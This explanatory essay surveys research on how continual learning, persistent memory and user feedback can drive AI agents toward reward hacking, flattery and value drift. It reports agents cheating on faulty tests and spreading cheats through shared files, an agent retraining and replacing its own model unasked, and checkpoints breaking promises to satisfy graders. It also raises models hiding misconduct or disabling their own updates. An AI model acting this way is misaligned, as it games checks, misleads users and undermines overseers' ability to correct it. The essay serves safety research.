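A safety test describes a model only as it was when tested, so later changes to the weights can make the result out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives an example of this happening without any attack. Users sometimes push back when an assistant refuses a request, and many of them have legitimate reasons. An assistant that learns from their satisfaction may become more likely to give in, even to later users whose reasons are bad.

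*Towards trustworthy agentic AI (2026)*, a survey of agent safety and security, warns that an update can remove safety behaviour while the agent's capabilities stay the same or improve, and that a model trained on deployment logs can learn from users' attempts to break its rules. Tests of ordinary usefulness may not reveal either problem. Wang and colleagues also list malicious feedback as an unsolved problem for OpenClaw-RL, along with the risk that the weights will absorb private information.

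Giving each user a personal agent leaves a company with many more models to test. A user who produces 50 scored reactions a day would trigger about three OpenClaw-RL updates, so a company with 100,000 such users would have to keep track of 100,000 models and about 300,000 updates a day. A shared model would be much easier to test, and it learned faster in Wang and colleagues' experiment. But any bad habit it picked up from one user could affect the others.

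Testing after every update is expensive. As the Oxford piece points out, a model that learns from all its interactions also learns from its tests, and could learn to behave well only when it recognises one. Developers could avoid this by testing a separate copy and discarding what the copy learns.

### Keeping updates within limits

How serious these problems become depends on how far updates can change the model. The post that cites the student example calls updates bounded if they keep the agent within some distance of the checkpoint that underwent safety testing, and unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from it. The post also distinguishes updates that people can read, such as text, from opaque changes to weights. It describes unbounded, opaque updates as the most dangerous combination and expresses hope that companies will not release agents that learn this way to the public.

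A drift limit turns this distinction into a rule. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection (2026)* expresses it as a constraint on training:

change in the safety measure by step t ≤ δ

Here δ is the largest loss of safety that the developer will accept. The Oxford piece proposes that exceeding such a limit should automatically trigger new tests. The safety measure in the 2026 paper takes a lot of computation because it requires testing many slightly altered versions of the model. The paper's method therefore identifies and excludes training examples that cause unusually large drift.

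Another difficulty is deciding what to measure. A limit of 1% on the average change in a model's answers would still let the model change completely on one request in 200, if it didn't change on the rest. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained with 2% gameable users changed selectively like this.

The research systems limit the size of each update, mainly to keep training stable. This slows drift but does not cap the total. Sleep-Time Training starts each night from the previous night's final checkpoint, sets the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model to zero, and does not choose among checkpoints. That is reasonable in a three-night experiment, but an assistant that trained this way for a year would need a fixed reference point. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents (2026)* cites simulations in which agents without such restraints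 diverged substantially after about 1,000 interactions, a figure it presents as an order-of-magnitude estimate. At 50 interactions a day, a user would reach that number in about three weeks.

Update logs would help developers investigate a problem after it appears. OpenClaw-RL's training samples are fairly easy to read because each contains an answer, a reaction, and a vote or a hint. The self-teaching method's signals are also readable. For example, when a user asks for a more formal email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get strong negative values. But a developer who understands each update may still not know how 1,000 of them together have changed the weights. The logs would also contain the user's private conversations.

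Repeated character training would retrain the agent on its intended values and manner before each release. The post suggests doing a small amount of this training each day, in a cycle similar to Cursor's, and expresses cautious optimism that better methods will make the intended character harder to override. But Williams and colleagues' safety data did not prevent harm in therapy conversations, which gives some reason for doubt.

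In the self-teaching experiments, the model kept earlier preferences when later ones were compatible with them, but abandoned a preference when its user began asking for the opposite. If character training behaves similarly, it will last while the user's wishes fit the developer's intentions and weaken when they conflict. But the experiments tested preferences about writing style, and values that a developer trained in more deeply might last longer.

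The Oxford piece also suggests separating the parts of a model that encode safety from the parts that learn during use, but it says that none of its proposals is fully developed. For now, the best-supported precaution is probably the older practice of testing each update before deploying it, though this loses much of the speed that makes these systems attractive.

All these limits assume that the agent cannot bypass them. When a reader objected that the post had left out wireheading, the reply was that an agent can learn continually without access to its own reward mechanism, but that continual learning makes both this access and the knowledge needed to exploit it more likely. OpenClaw-RL runs the judge and the training software on a server, separate from the user's computer where the agent works. That separation matters because Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*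 reports that an agent on a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced its own model without being told to.

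## Persistent memory without retraining

Persistent memory can let users' approval shape a model's later behaviour without any change to its weights. Suppose the tax assistant wrongly tells a client that the rent is deductible, gets a thumbs-up and writes "clients appreciate it when I find deductions" in its notes. It may well give the next client the same wrong answer. The approval has made the behaviour that earned it more likely, as reward does in training, although this is not a live reward channel.

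### Who writes the notes

Products differ in who writes the text that the model reads in later sessions.

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two sources that ChatGPT can draw on: details that users explicitly ask it to remember, such as dietary preferences, and past chats. Users can switch off either. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, a background process called "dreaming" automatically picks out useful information from past chats, so users don't choose what it keeps or how it is worded. By OpenAI's measure, ChatGPT's adherence to people's preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026.

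Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also has two kinds of memory, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Users write standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, and the agent writes its own notes based on the users' corrections and preferences. Both go into the model's input at the start of every session, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's notes are included. Coding agents can also use skill files, which hold instructions for particular kinds of task. When several agents share a file, a line that one agent adds can influence all the others.

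Anthropic describes these files as context that Claude reads, not as settings that the software enforces. A user who wants to rule out an action has to install a separate check that runs before the agent uses a tool. The effect of a note therefore depends on whether the model follows it.

### How approval becomes a habit

With memory, approval can strengthen a behaviour in four steps:

1. The agent acts, and a user or an automatic check approves.
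2. The agent records what it did and how well it went.
3. In a later session, software retrieves the record because the new task looks similar.
4. The model imitates the recorded action. If that wins approval too, the agent adds another favourable record.

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, argue that the score stored with each record acts as a reward signal. In their model, the influence of a record is

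influence = probability of retrieval × trust in the record

A higher score can make the software retrieve a record more often and make the model trust it more. Suppose the probability of retrieving a record with score Q is proportional to e^(Q/T), where a smaller T means a stronger preference for high scores. The tax assistant has nine correct records, each with a score of 1, and the mistaken one about the rent. With T at 0.5, the software retrieves the mistaken record 1.5% of the time if its score is 0, but 10% if a happy client has raised its score to 1. Software that ignores scores when choosing records may still show the scores to the model, which can then trust the mistaken record more.

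Agents often have to score their own work because nobody tells them whether it was right. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. Having a stronger model rescore the records helped little, because it tended to make the same mistakes. Checking the answers against retrieved evidence worked much better.

Memory can still be useful on balance. In a test of writing database queries, an agent got 52.4% right without memory and 54.0% with self-scored memory. Correcting inflated scores raised accuracy to 56.9%. A company that judged the memory feature by overall accuracy would keep it, even though some stored mistakes would continue to spread.

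### Reward hacking within a single context

Researchers studied how fixed models exploit feedback before they studied lasting memory. In 2024 Pan, Jones and colleagues showed that feedback loops can induce reward hacking without weight updates (recounted in Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*). This is usually called in-context reward hacking. A model repeatedly revises its output in response to feedback, and its revisions come to satisfy the feedback instead of the purpose behind it.

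*COBALT* (2026) tested this with programming tasks in which some of the test cases were wrong. The models could change their own code but not the tests. Even recent models often changed their code to fit the faulty feedback.

Earlier training had presumably given these models the habit of responding to feedback, and the faulty tests led them to apply it to the wrong goal. The models did not learn to value passing tests during the task. Without memory, the effect ends with the conversation, but an agent that saves its successful revisions can carry the effect into the next conversation.

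### Agents that revise their own memory

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when such records build up. In one experiment, an agent built on the coding model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software repairs and wrote down strategies for later use. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies in its input and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced the harmful result rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

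The decline was probably a side effect of advice on how to get a job done rather than reward hacking, because repairing software does not reward an agent for agreeing to harmful requests. Still, it shows that notes from harmless work can be enough to weaken a model's safety training.

Shao and colleagues tested something closer to a reward channel. They prepared 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they received. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had received good feedback before but now harmed the user or the company. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the histories, no model made an unsafe choice in any case. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the result shows how strongly a misleading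 record can affect a model but not how often agents would accumulate one.

In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent built up its own history over 100 rounds and received ten test requests every ten rounds. It behaved steadily at first, then became much less safe at round 60. The logs from shortly before include an unreasonable refund that the agent granted and the high rating it received. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

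This is the clearest example of the four steps, although it comes from a single simulated setting. It also shows that memory can change behavior faster than training can. A single rating usually changes a model's weights only slightly, but one vivid record was apparently enough to change this agent's refund policy.

Shao and colleagues then told the agents to treat memories as references and to decide independently. This reduced unsafe choices in the reward-hacking cases from 71.8% to 51.4% on average, and raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. The instruction helps, but the model weighs it like any other text and may not follow it.

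### Stored profiles and flattery

Memory can encourage flattery even if it contains no ratings, because the model can infer from a user's profile what that user wants to hear. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with plain chat history, using five models. The memory systems made the models more likely to agree with users instead of answering correctly. Much of the increase came from the step in which software extracts facts from earlier conversations. Perhaps a short note that a user believes something leaves out the doubts and context of the original chat.

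*PersistBench* (2026) tested models on objective questions while their memory held false beliefs or extreme views. The models often repeated these views without being pressed to agree. In some samples that described the user as an expert, models deferred to the user's mistakes. *OP-Bench* (2026) also tests whether a model will go along with a user who refers to something made up that is not in its memory.

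The effect varies by model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked profiles to more agreement in several models but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was poor at building profiles. Information about the user also did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) can help find the cause by comparing a model's answers to the same question with no profile, with the user's own profile and with that of a very different person. If the wrong profile increased agreement as much as the right one, the model would be reacting to the presence of a profile rather than to what it had learned about the user.

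None of this requires a reward channel, because the profile supplies the information and the tendency to please people comes from earlier training. But the combination can become worse if a company then trains on ratings, as happened when Williams and colleagues trained their therapy chatbot with notes about each user.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents share records, one agent's success can influence others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest test of this, with 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agents. The experiments used six commercial models, but about 16,000 of the agents ran on one, GPT-5.6 Luna.

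Each agent received a programming task with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions banned tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem. In most team experiments, agents could open a file with their teammates' earlier code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not.

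The main results for GPT-5.6 Luna come from several separate experiments:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

Approval mattered, since agents copied the same cheat much less often when its acceptance had been reversed. Even the prospect of approval had an effect. When agents working alone read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and were not told this. But a file containing a cheat also gave agents a working method for a problem with no honest solution, which helps explain why many copied rejected cheats.

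Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In networks where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In teams, however, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat had been accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

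In these experiments, cheating spread through shared context, without retraining and mostly without long-term memory. Agents read a file about the previous round's work. Vaid tested separately whether the habit carried over to a new problem with an empty file. Within the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a gap that could be due to chance with 168 agents in each group. On the second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

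Hu and colleagues did find spread through shared memory. They paired an ordinary coding agent with one that had learned in training to trick the testing software. In each round, both agents solved the same new task and stored their code and test results for the ordinary agent to consult later. The cheating spread most strongly to Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7. The shared memory contained the code alongside a passing result, whereas Vaid's fresh agents had only notes, which may explain why the two studies' results differed.

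In related experiments, Hu and colleagues passed code along a chain of agents, each of which learned from its predecessor's passing submissions. They derive a condition for a rare cheat to spread:

R = k × θ / u

Here k is the number of examples that each agent sees, θ the chance that it adopts the cheat when exactly one example contains it, and u its success rate when none does. Cheating grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With five examples and a 10% chance of adoption, R is 1.25 for an agent that succeeds 40% of the time without cheating, but 0.625 for one that succeeds 80% of the time. Honest successes make cheats a smaller share of the stored examples, so a shared store of "what worked" is riskiest for tasks that agents can rarely do without cheating.

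### Whether goals could spread the same way

A goal stored in an agent's memory could affect anything the agent does, not just the particular tasks that a stored trick would help with. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that an ambitious goal might need to arise only once, whether by chance, because of an unusually large task, or because an agent reflects on what it wants. An agent with such a goal would have reason to recruit other agents through memory files, chat channels or shared code. An agent that cares only about its current task would not, so the ambitious goal could become dominant over time.

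*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* makes a similar argument. Until recently, whatever a model concluded about its goals was lost when the session ended. If a model can save those conclusions in a memory that other copies read, the conclusions can spread directly. A chatbot without such a memory has to persuade people to carry its text into new conversations, and the post cites cases in which users did this for unusual chatbot personas.

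Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested the last part of this argument. They used a prompt to give one agent a harmful or unwanted goal that it could not carry out in its own session. An unaltered agent with the same memory then worked on an unrelated task. This second agent acted on the goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt had stated the goal, in 18% when the prompt had described only values, and in none when the prompt was ordinary.

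The researchers used an automated search to find prompts that produced the behaviour, so these rates show that goals can pass through memory, but not that agents will develop them. Evidence from outside experiments is also ambiguous. In a 2026 incident, agents under test shared exploits on an improvised message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* noted that the agents that found the board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

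### Reading, filtering and deleting notes

The main reply to these worries is that people can read and delete text. As the post on continual learning points out, a filter can also check what an agent has actually retained, not just what it was shown. Notes and weight updates differ in several ways:

| | Stored notes | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | One note can change behaviour at once, but only if software loads it and the model follows it | Usually need many examples, then affect the model without a reminder |
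| Legibility | People can read them, though their effect may be hard to predict | People can read the training data, but not easily what the model learned |
| Reversibility | Deleting every copy removes a single lesson | Restoring an old checkpoint removes all later lessons |

Das and colleagues tested a filter in which a language model screened each note before the agent could store it. The filter reduced the spread of goals from 58% of runs to 27%. It cut the success rate of openly harmful notes from 48% to 14%, but the rate for notes that could pass for ordinary office policy fell only from 68% to 40%. When the researchers took the memory tool away, some agents wrote to ordinary files instead.

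Readable notes can also help later agents. In one of the longer tests, an agent working on an unrelated task recognised the planted goal as malicious and added a warning to the memory. Later agents then stopped acting on the goal.

A note can be hard to delete fully because the same information may be stored in several places. OpenAI advises users who want ChatGPT to forget something to remove it from saved memories, the memory summary, old chats, stored files and connected apps. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent whose habits are all stored in files could reproduce them elsewhere without access to its weights.

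### Which of the five conditions memory meets

By itself, memory fully meets two of the conditions for the classic incentive to tamper with reward:

| Condition | Memory alone | Memory with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs can affect the feedback | Yes | Yes |
| Feedback updates the model in use | No, only the notes change | Yes, if the ratings train that model |
| Credit reaches beyond one interaction | Not automatically | Yes, if answers get credit for later ratings |
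| Something carries a strategy forward | Yes | Yes |
| The model understands the channel and seeks reward | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

Whether the second condition holds depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the model together with its notes, feedback does update it, and the refund agent shows how quickly that can happen. But the underlying model stays the same, so deleting the notes erases what the agent learned.

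A more important gap is in assigning credit over time. An agent might notice from its notes that clients who distrust accountants give better ratings, and plan accordingly. But it would have to infer this connection, whereas training on later ratings could reinforce the January answers even if the agent never noticed the connection.

Memory makes the fifth condition easier to meet in one respect, because a note such as "refund granted, five stars" shows the model the rating. A model that already pursued high ratings could use this information, but the note alone would not give a model that goal.

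Companies can combine persistent memory with retraining. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* says the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if a user leaves the relevant setting on. This does not mean it rewards models for what the memories contain. If a company did train on ratings of answers that drew on stored notes, deleting a note afterwards would leave the learned behavior in the weights.

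Notes can also outlast the model that wrote them. In half of the model pairs that Das and colleagues tested, a planted goal worked at least as well after a different model took over. A company that replaced its tax assistant's model every ten weeks could therefore still pass each model's notes on how to please clients to the next one.

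## Whether a model trained this way would pursue the reward itself

A model that flatters its users may have a habit that training reinforced, or it may be pursuing the reward and using flattery to get it. Classic wireheading requires an agent that pursues reward, but habits are enough to explain the flattery by OpenAI's model, the broken tool calls at Cursor, and the simulated therapist that encouraged drug use.

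A habit of pleasing the user and a desire for reward are hard to tell apart when pleasing the user is the best way to earn reward. Either one leads the tax assistant to give the same answer about rent, get the same thumbs-up and receive the same update. The difference appears only if the assistant finds another way to get reward, such as editing the log of its scores.

### The case that reward only shapes habits

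In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce "reward optimizers", meaning agents that reliably prefer getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Reward can change how an agent behaves without making the agent want reward.

If a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but training has given the robot no reason to want that. If it has come to care about tidy rooms, it has a reason not to press the button, because it would end up pressing the button instead of tidying. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading because it would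 likewise make them stop caring about what they value now.

A common reply is that training selects for high reward, so it must produce agents that seek reward. Turner answers that evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making that their aim. Selection for reward also favours wanting anything that always comes with reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training equally favours wanting the goal, wanting red objects and wanting reward.

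Some proofs show that reinforcement learning converges to the policy that earns the most reward, but their conditions rarely hold outside simple problems. Turner points out that a person whose learning met those conditions would eventually cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. Real agents never try most of the options available to them, so training never reinforces those options.

The sceptics' case seems even stronger for products with many users, because influencing one person barely changes the next update. The updates also start from a model that its developers have already trained to be honest and helpful. If that training made the model care about correct tax advice, it is in the same position as the robot that likes tidy rooms.

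But a large and varied public could also encourage reward-seeking. Turner concedes that a broad mix of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward because, unlike skill at mazes, they help with every task. Users with different tastes create such a mix. Flattery annoys some of them, but working out what each person rewards succeeds with everyone. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to work out what each of two groups of users rewarded, despite its earlier safety training.

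### Models that have already read about reward

Turner's 2022 essay left open what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. One of Turner's arguments at the time was that an agent learns to do its task before it has any concept of reward, so thoughts about reward develop too late to become its main motive. Turner has since withdrawn this argument for language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning may strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has. The pretraining text also describes clever AIs as pursuing reward, and the model may learn to act the same way.

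Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously. On this view, nearly all the cheating people have observed in language models consists of unintended solutions to badly specified tasks. A model that writes "to get higher reward" may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well.

Other critics reject more of the original argument. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* cites the online writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. One argument for this is that a simple update rule can produce a network that itself learns and plans while it runs. That network may plan to get reward even though the update rule does no planning. It may equally plan for something else, so we can't tell from the algorithm alone what a model will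 pursue.

### Why training might favour fitness-seeking

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) extends the concern from reward to anything that helps a motive survive training and selection. The essay describes several kinds of fitness-seeker:

- A model may want reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. For the tax assistant, that could be one rated answer or a whole conversation.
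- It may care only about how strongly training will reinforce its present action.
- It may want developers to deploy it, and give up reward now if that helps. Such a model would try to win an A/B test.

The argument builds on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), which compares motives by how far each would cause itself to be selected. Fitness-seeking does well by this standard, and so does scheming, in which a model behaves well only to serve some long-term goal of its own. A combination of narrower drives can also do well if it produces the right behaviour.

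Redwood Research gives two reasons why training might favour fitness-seeking over the alternatives. First, a single goal that applies everywhere is reinforced in every task, whereas each goal in a patchwork is reinforced only in some. Second, a schemer has to take the extra step of reasoning that doing well now serves its later goal, and that step may disappear if it makes no difference during training.

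This partially answers Turner, who also accepts that many motives fit the same rewards. Simplicity may favour one of them, but people's motives are still mixed after very long natural selection. Redwood Research itself considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

Fitness-seekers would be safer than schemers in several ways. Redwood Research argues that many would take little to satisfy, since a developer can just enter a high score. They would also be selfish, so a copy that cares only about its own reward would report another copy's misconduct if doing so earned it reward. And they would be easier to notice, because a model that wants reward on this episode can't wait years for a better opportunity. Developers could offer a model real control of its reward inside an isolated container and see whether it sets the score to the maximum. A reward-seeker should accept if it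 believes the offer, while a schemer would probably decline. A model that wants to stay deployed is harder to catch, since it has reason to hide misconduct.

One remaining danger is that the model does good work only where someone will check it. Another is that outsiders could get its help by promising it reward. A far more capable model might also decide that taking control is the most reliable way to secure even a modest reward.

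### Evidence that models track what graders reward

In March 2026 OpenAI reported on "metagaming", its term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of a task's scenario. It examined versions of the reasoning model o3 from a period of reinforcement learning before any safety training. Over that period, the share of samples on alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming more broadly also rose on tests of engineering ability. In one transcript, the model considered which answer would "maximize final reward". Metagaming also rose in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning does not explain the trend.

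Such text shows that a model thinks about graders, but not that the thought affects its choices. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this by changing what o3 checkpoints believed:

1. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents in which the automatic grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
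2. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then do a coding task that required it.
4. The researchers compared how often each copy broke its promise.

For choices of coding style, they measure the difference in log-odds:

gap = log [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log [p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of a behaviour when the grader favours it and when the grader opposes it. Applying the same formula to the broken promises gives:

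| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint followed the grader much more closely, even though the documents always said the company's leadership wanted the opposite. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test about falsifying records. In tests of coding style, the model also became more sensitive to the grader during training, while the way it weighed users, company leadership and European law against each other changed comparatively little.

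Training models on reward hacking made them shift further towards the grader's preferred coding style. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues also describe an Anthropic experiment on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

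This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make models act on beliefs about reward. It doesn't meet Turner's definition, because a checkpoint that broke its promise both finished the task and got the reward. In one transcript that comes closer, a user asked for an odd number, technical data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint ignored the user's request. But the researchers picked that example by hand, and they leave open whether the model valued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

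The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that released models receive, and the graders were automatic scorers rather than users. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model may follow simple rules about satisfying users in ordinary chat but reason about graders in agentic tasks that resemble its training. If so, reward-seeking is more likely in a coding agent than in a companion app.

Released models occasionally reason this way in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent Codex and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's turns. The model never showed awareness of the system in which it was deployed in these cases.

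### Whether a live channel would give the motive something to seek

Redwood Research considers it unclear, perhaps even to the model, what a model that wants reward should do after release, when nothing it does earns any. Rewarding the model during deployment would seem to remove this uncertainty. This is an inference rather than an experimental result, though Redwood Research similarly reasons that training during deployment would give reward-seekers a clear reward to seek.

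Redwood Research suggests that a frozen model might act as if it were still in training, because it can't rule that out. Let p be the probability it gives to an answer being scored and r the reward for that answer, so that its expected reward is p × r. If the model pursues only reward, it would choose the answer with the highest r whether p is 1% or 100%, so adding a live feedback channel would not change its choice.

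The channel matters more for a model with mixed motives. Suppose the tax assistant values honesty at 0.1 on the same scale as its ratings, and a mistaken "yes" about the rent earns 0.8 more than an honest "no". It prefers the mistaken answer if

p × 0.8 > 0.1

so the threshold is 12.5%. A frozen assistant that sees a 5% chance of being in training answers honestly. An assistant that knows users' ratings will train it does not. Redwood Research thinks that much of the risk comes from models that are only partly fitness-seeking, and these are the models whose behaviour a live channel could change.

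The assistant must also know or suspect that the channel exists. It might learn this from the product's documentation, or training might teach it to recognise rated conversations. Even then, an assistant that cares only about reinforcement of its own actions gains nothing from good ratings if the company trains each new version from a base model.

Redwood Research expects training during deployment to help in some respects. A model that must keep earning reward has less room to drift towards other goals, and a clear reward gives it less reason to reflect on its goals. But developers may train away only the misconduct they notice. A capable model might also maintain the code that trains it, and could subtly alter that code to reinforce its own behaviour.

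Selfishness could also disappear. If the score reflects the success of a whole deployment, the model may treat everything it does there as one episode, and its actions would then share a goal. This could happen if the score were based on the tax company's annual revenue, but not if each answer were rated separately.

### How values could change on the job

A model's values could also shift during use even if it never wanted reward. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series on agents that keep learning, argues that developers would lose control over how their models generalise. Before release, a company can remove training tasks that teach bad habits. But an agent that learns on the job trains on whatever the job rewards, and by default nobody has chosen its tasks with its values in mind. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and become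 less honest about their time, or who work in sales and become better at manipulation.

Bad habits may also spread, since training a model on one narrow kind of misconduct can make it misbehave much more widely, and researchers can't yet predict this well. Jobs that last weeks might also teach an agent to plan for distant outcomes. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many existing alignment techniques assume a single, unchanging base model, so developers would have to deal with these changes using methods built for a different situation.

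The series also expects agents to reflect on their values. The post uses Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for coming to see one's existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Someone with ordinary moral views may become a utilitarian in this way, and end up either caring more about animals or defending something monstrous. Several things could prompt an agent to reflect:

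- Its values may conflict. If helpfulness and honesty clash every time a client asks about rent, the tax assistant might decide that helpfulness comes first.
- Developers may ask for reflection, as Anthropic does in the document that sets out Claude's intended values.
- The agent may face a situation in which people's preferences are unclear.
- Its picture of the world may change. An agent that values conscious welfare might, for example, conclude that consciousness does not exist.

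Persistent memory would let a model's conclusions last beyond the conversation. Not all the resulting changes to its values would be bad, and the post regards some refinement of values as necessary. But questioning how to do a task does not have to lead an agent to question why it should do the task, and a developer might succeed in building agents that question only how.

Researchers disagree about how far this would go. The series surveyed a small group and published answers from nine people, including staff at Redwood Research and the testing organisation METR. The survey defined "transformative" AI as systems able to do the work of most full-time jobs, or work that earns more than half of all wages.

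| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Will continually learning agents reflect on their goals? | 8 of 9 expect this |
| Will reflection significantly shift the goals of early transformative agents? | 3 of 7 expect this |
| Will continually learning agents be widespread within three years? | 5 of 7 put it below 50%, including 3 below 30% |
| Will the first transformative AIs be continual learners? | 4 of 6 put it above 50%, including 3 above 70% |

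On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. One respondent thought an agent with a single dominant goal would have less reason to adopt another through reflection. The organisers describe the survey as low-effort, and the group is too small to represent the field. Still, the survey shows that people who expect agents to reflect don't necessarily expect their goals to drift.

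### Whether continued training would correct the problem

The hopeful view is that developers can keep correcting a model that keeps learning. The post on continual learning suggests that developers could quickly retrain an agent that misbehaves in a new situation, which might work better than the usual fix of rewriting its instructions. Cursor's engineers did something similar when they changed the reward after Composer began avoiding edits.

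In an earlier online discussion, Evan Hubinger, who helped develop the theory of models that learn unintended goals, saw no reason why online learning should make a model less likely to have a wrong goal that looks right in training. He argued that at any step n, a system that learns online is equivalent to one that trained on steps 1 to n − 1 and is then deployed for step n. A later update also can't undo irreversible harm done at step n, such as the tax company's agent destroying its clients' only records.

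Hubinger agreed that continued updates might make it harder for a deceptive model to act on its real goal. A model that expects correction might also misbehave sooner, while the damage can still be repaired, and so warn its developers. But another participant described a strategy in which the model behaves well until it can edit its own code and switch off the updates.

Correction also requires someone to recognise the problem and change what training rewards. More ratings from the same users would not correct the tax assistant's mistaken "yes", because their ratings taught it that answer. Even a well-aimed correction may change only what a model believes about its graders. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker can respond to training by learning what is rewarded in that particular setting, while still seeking reward.

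OpenAI's results show how hard it can be to judge whether a correction worked. The company compared the late checkpoint of o3 with the version it released after safety training:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Keeping honest records under pressure | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Answering questions when a high score would block deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |

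Misconduct also fell in the test of honest record-keeping, from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. The researchers were still working on a way to tell which.
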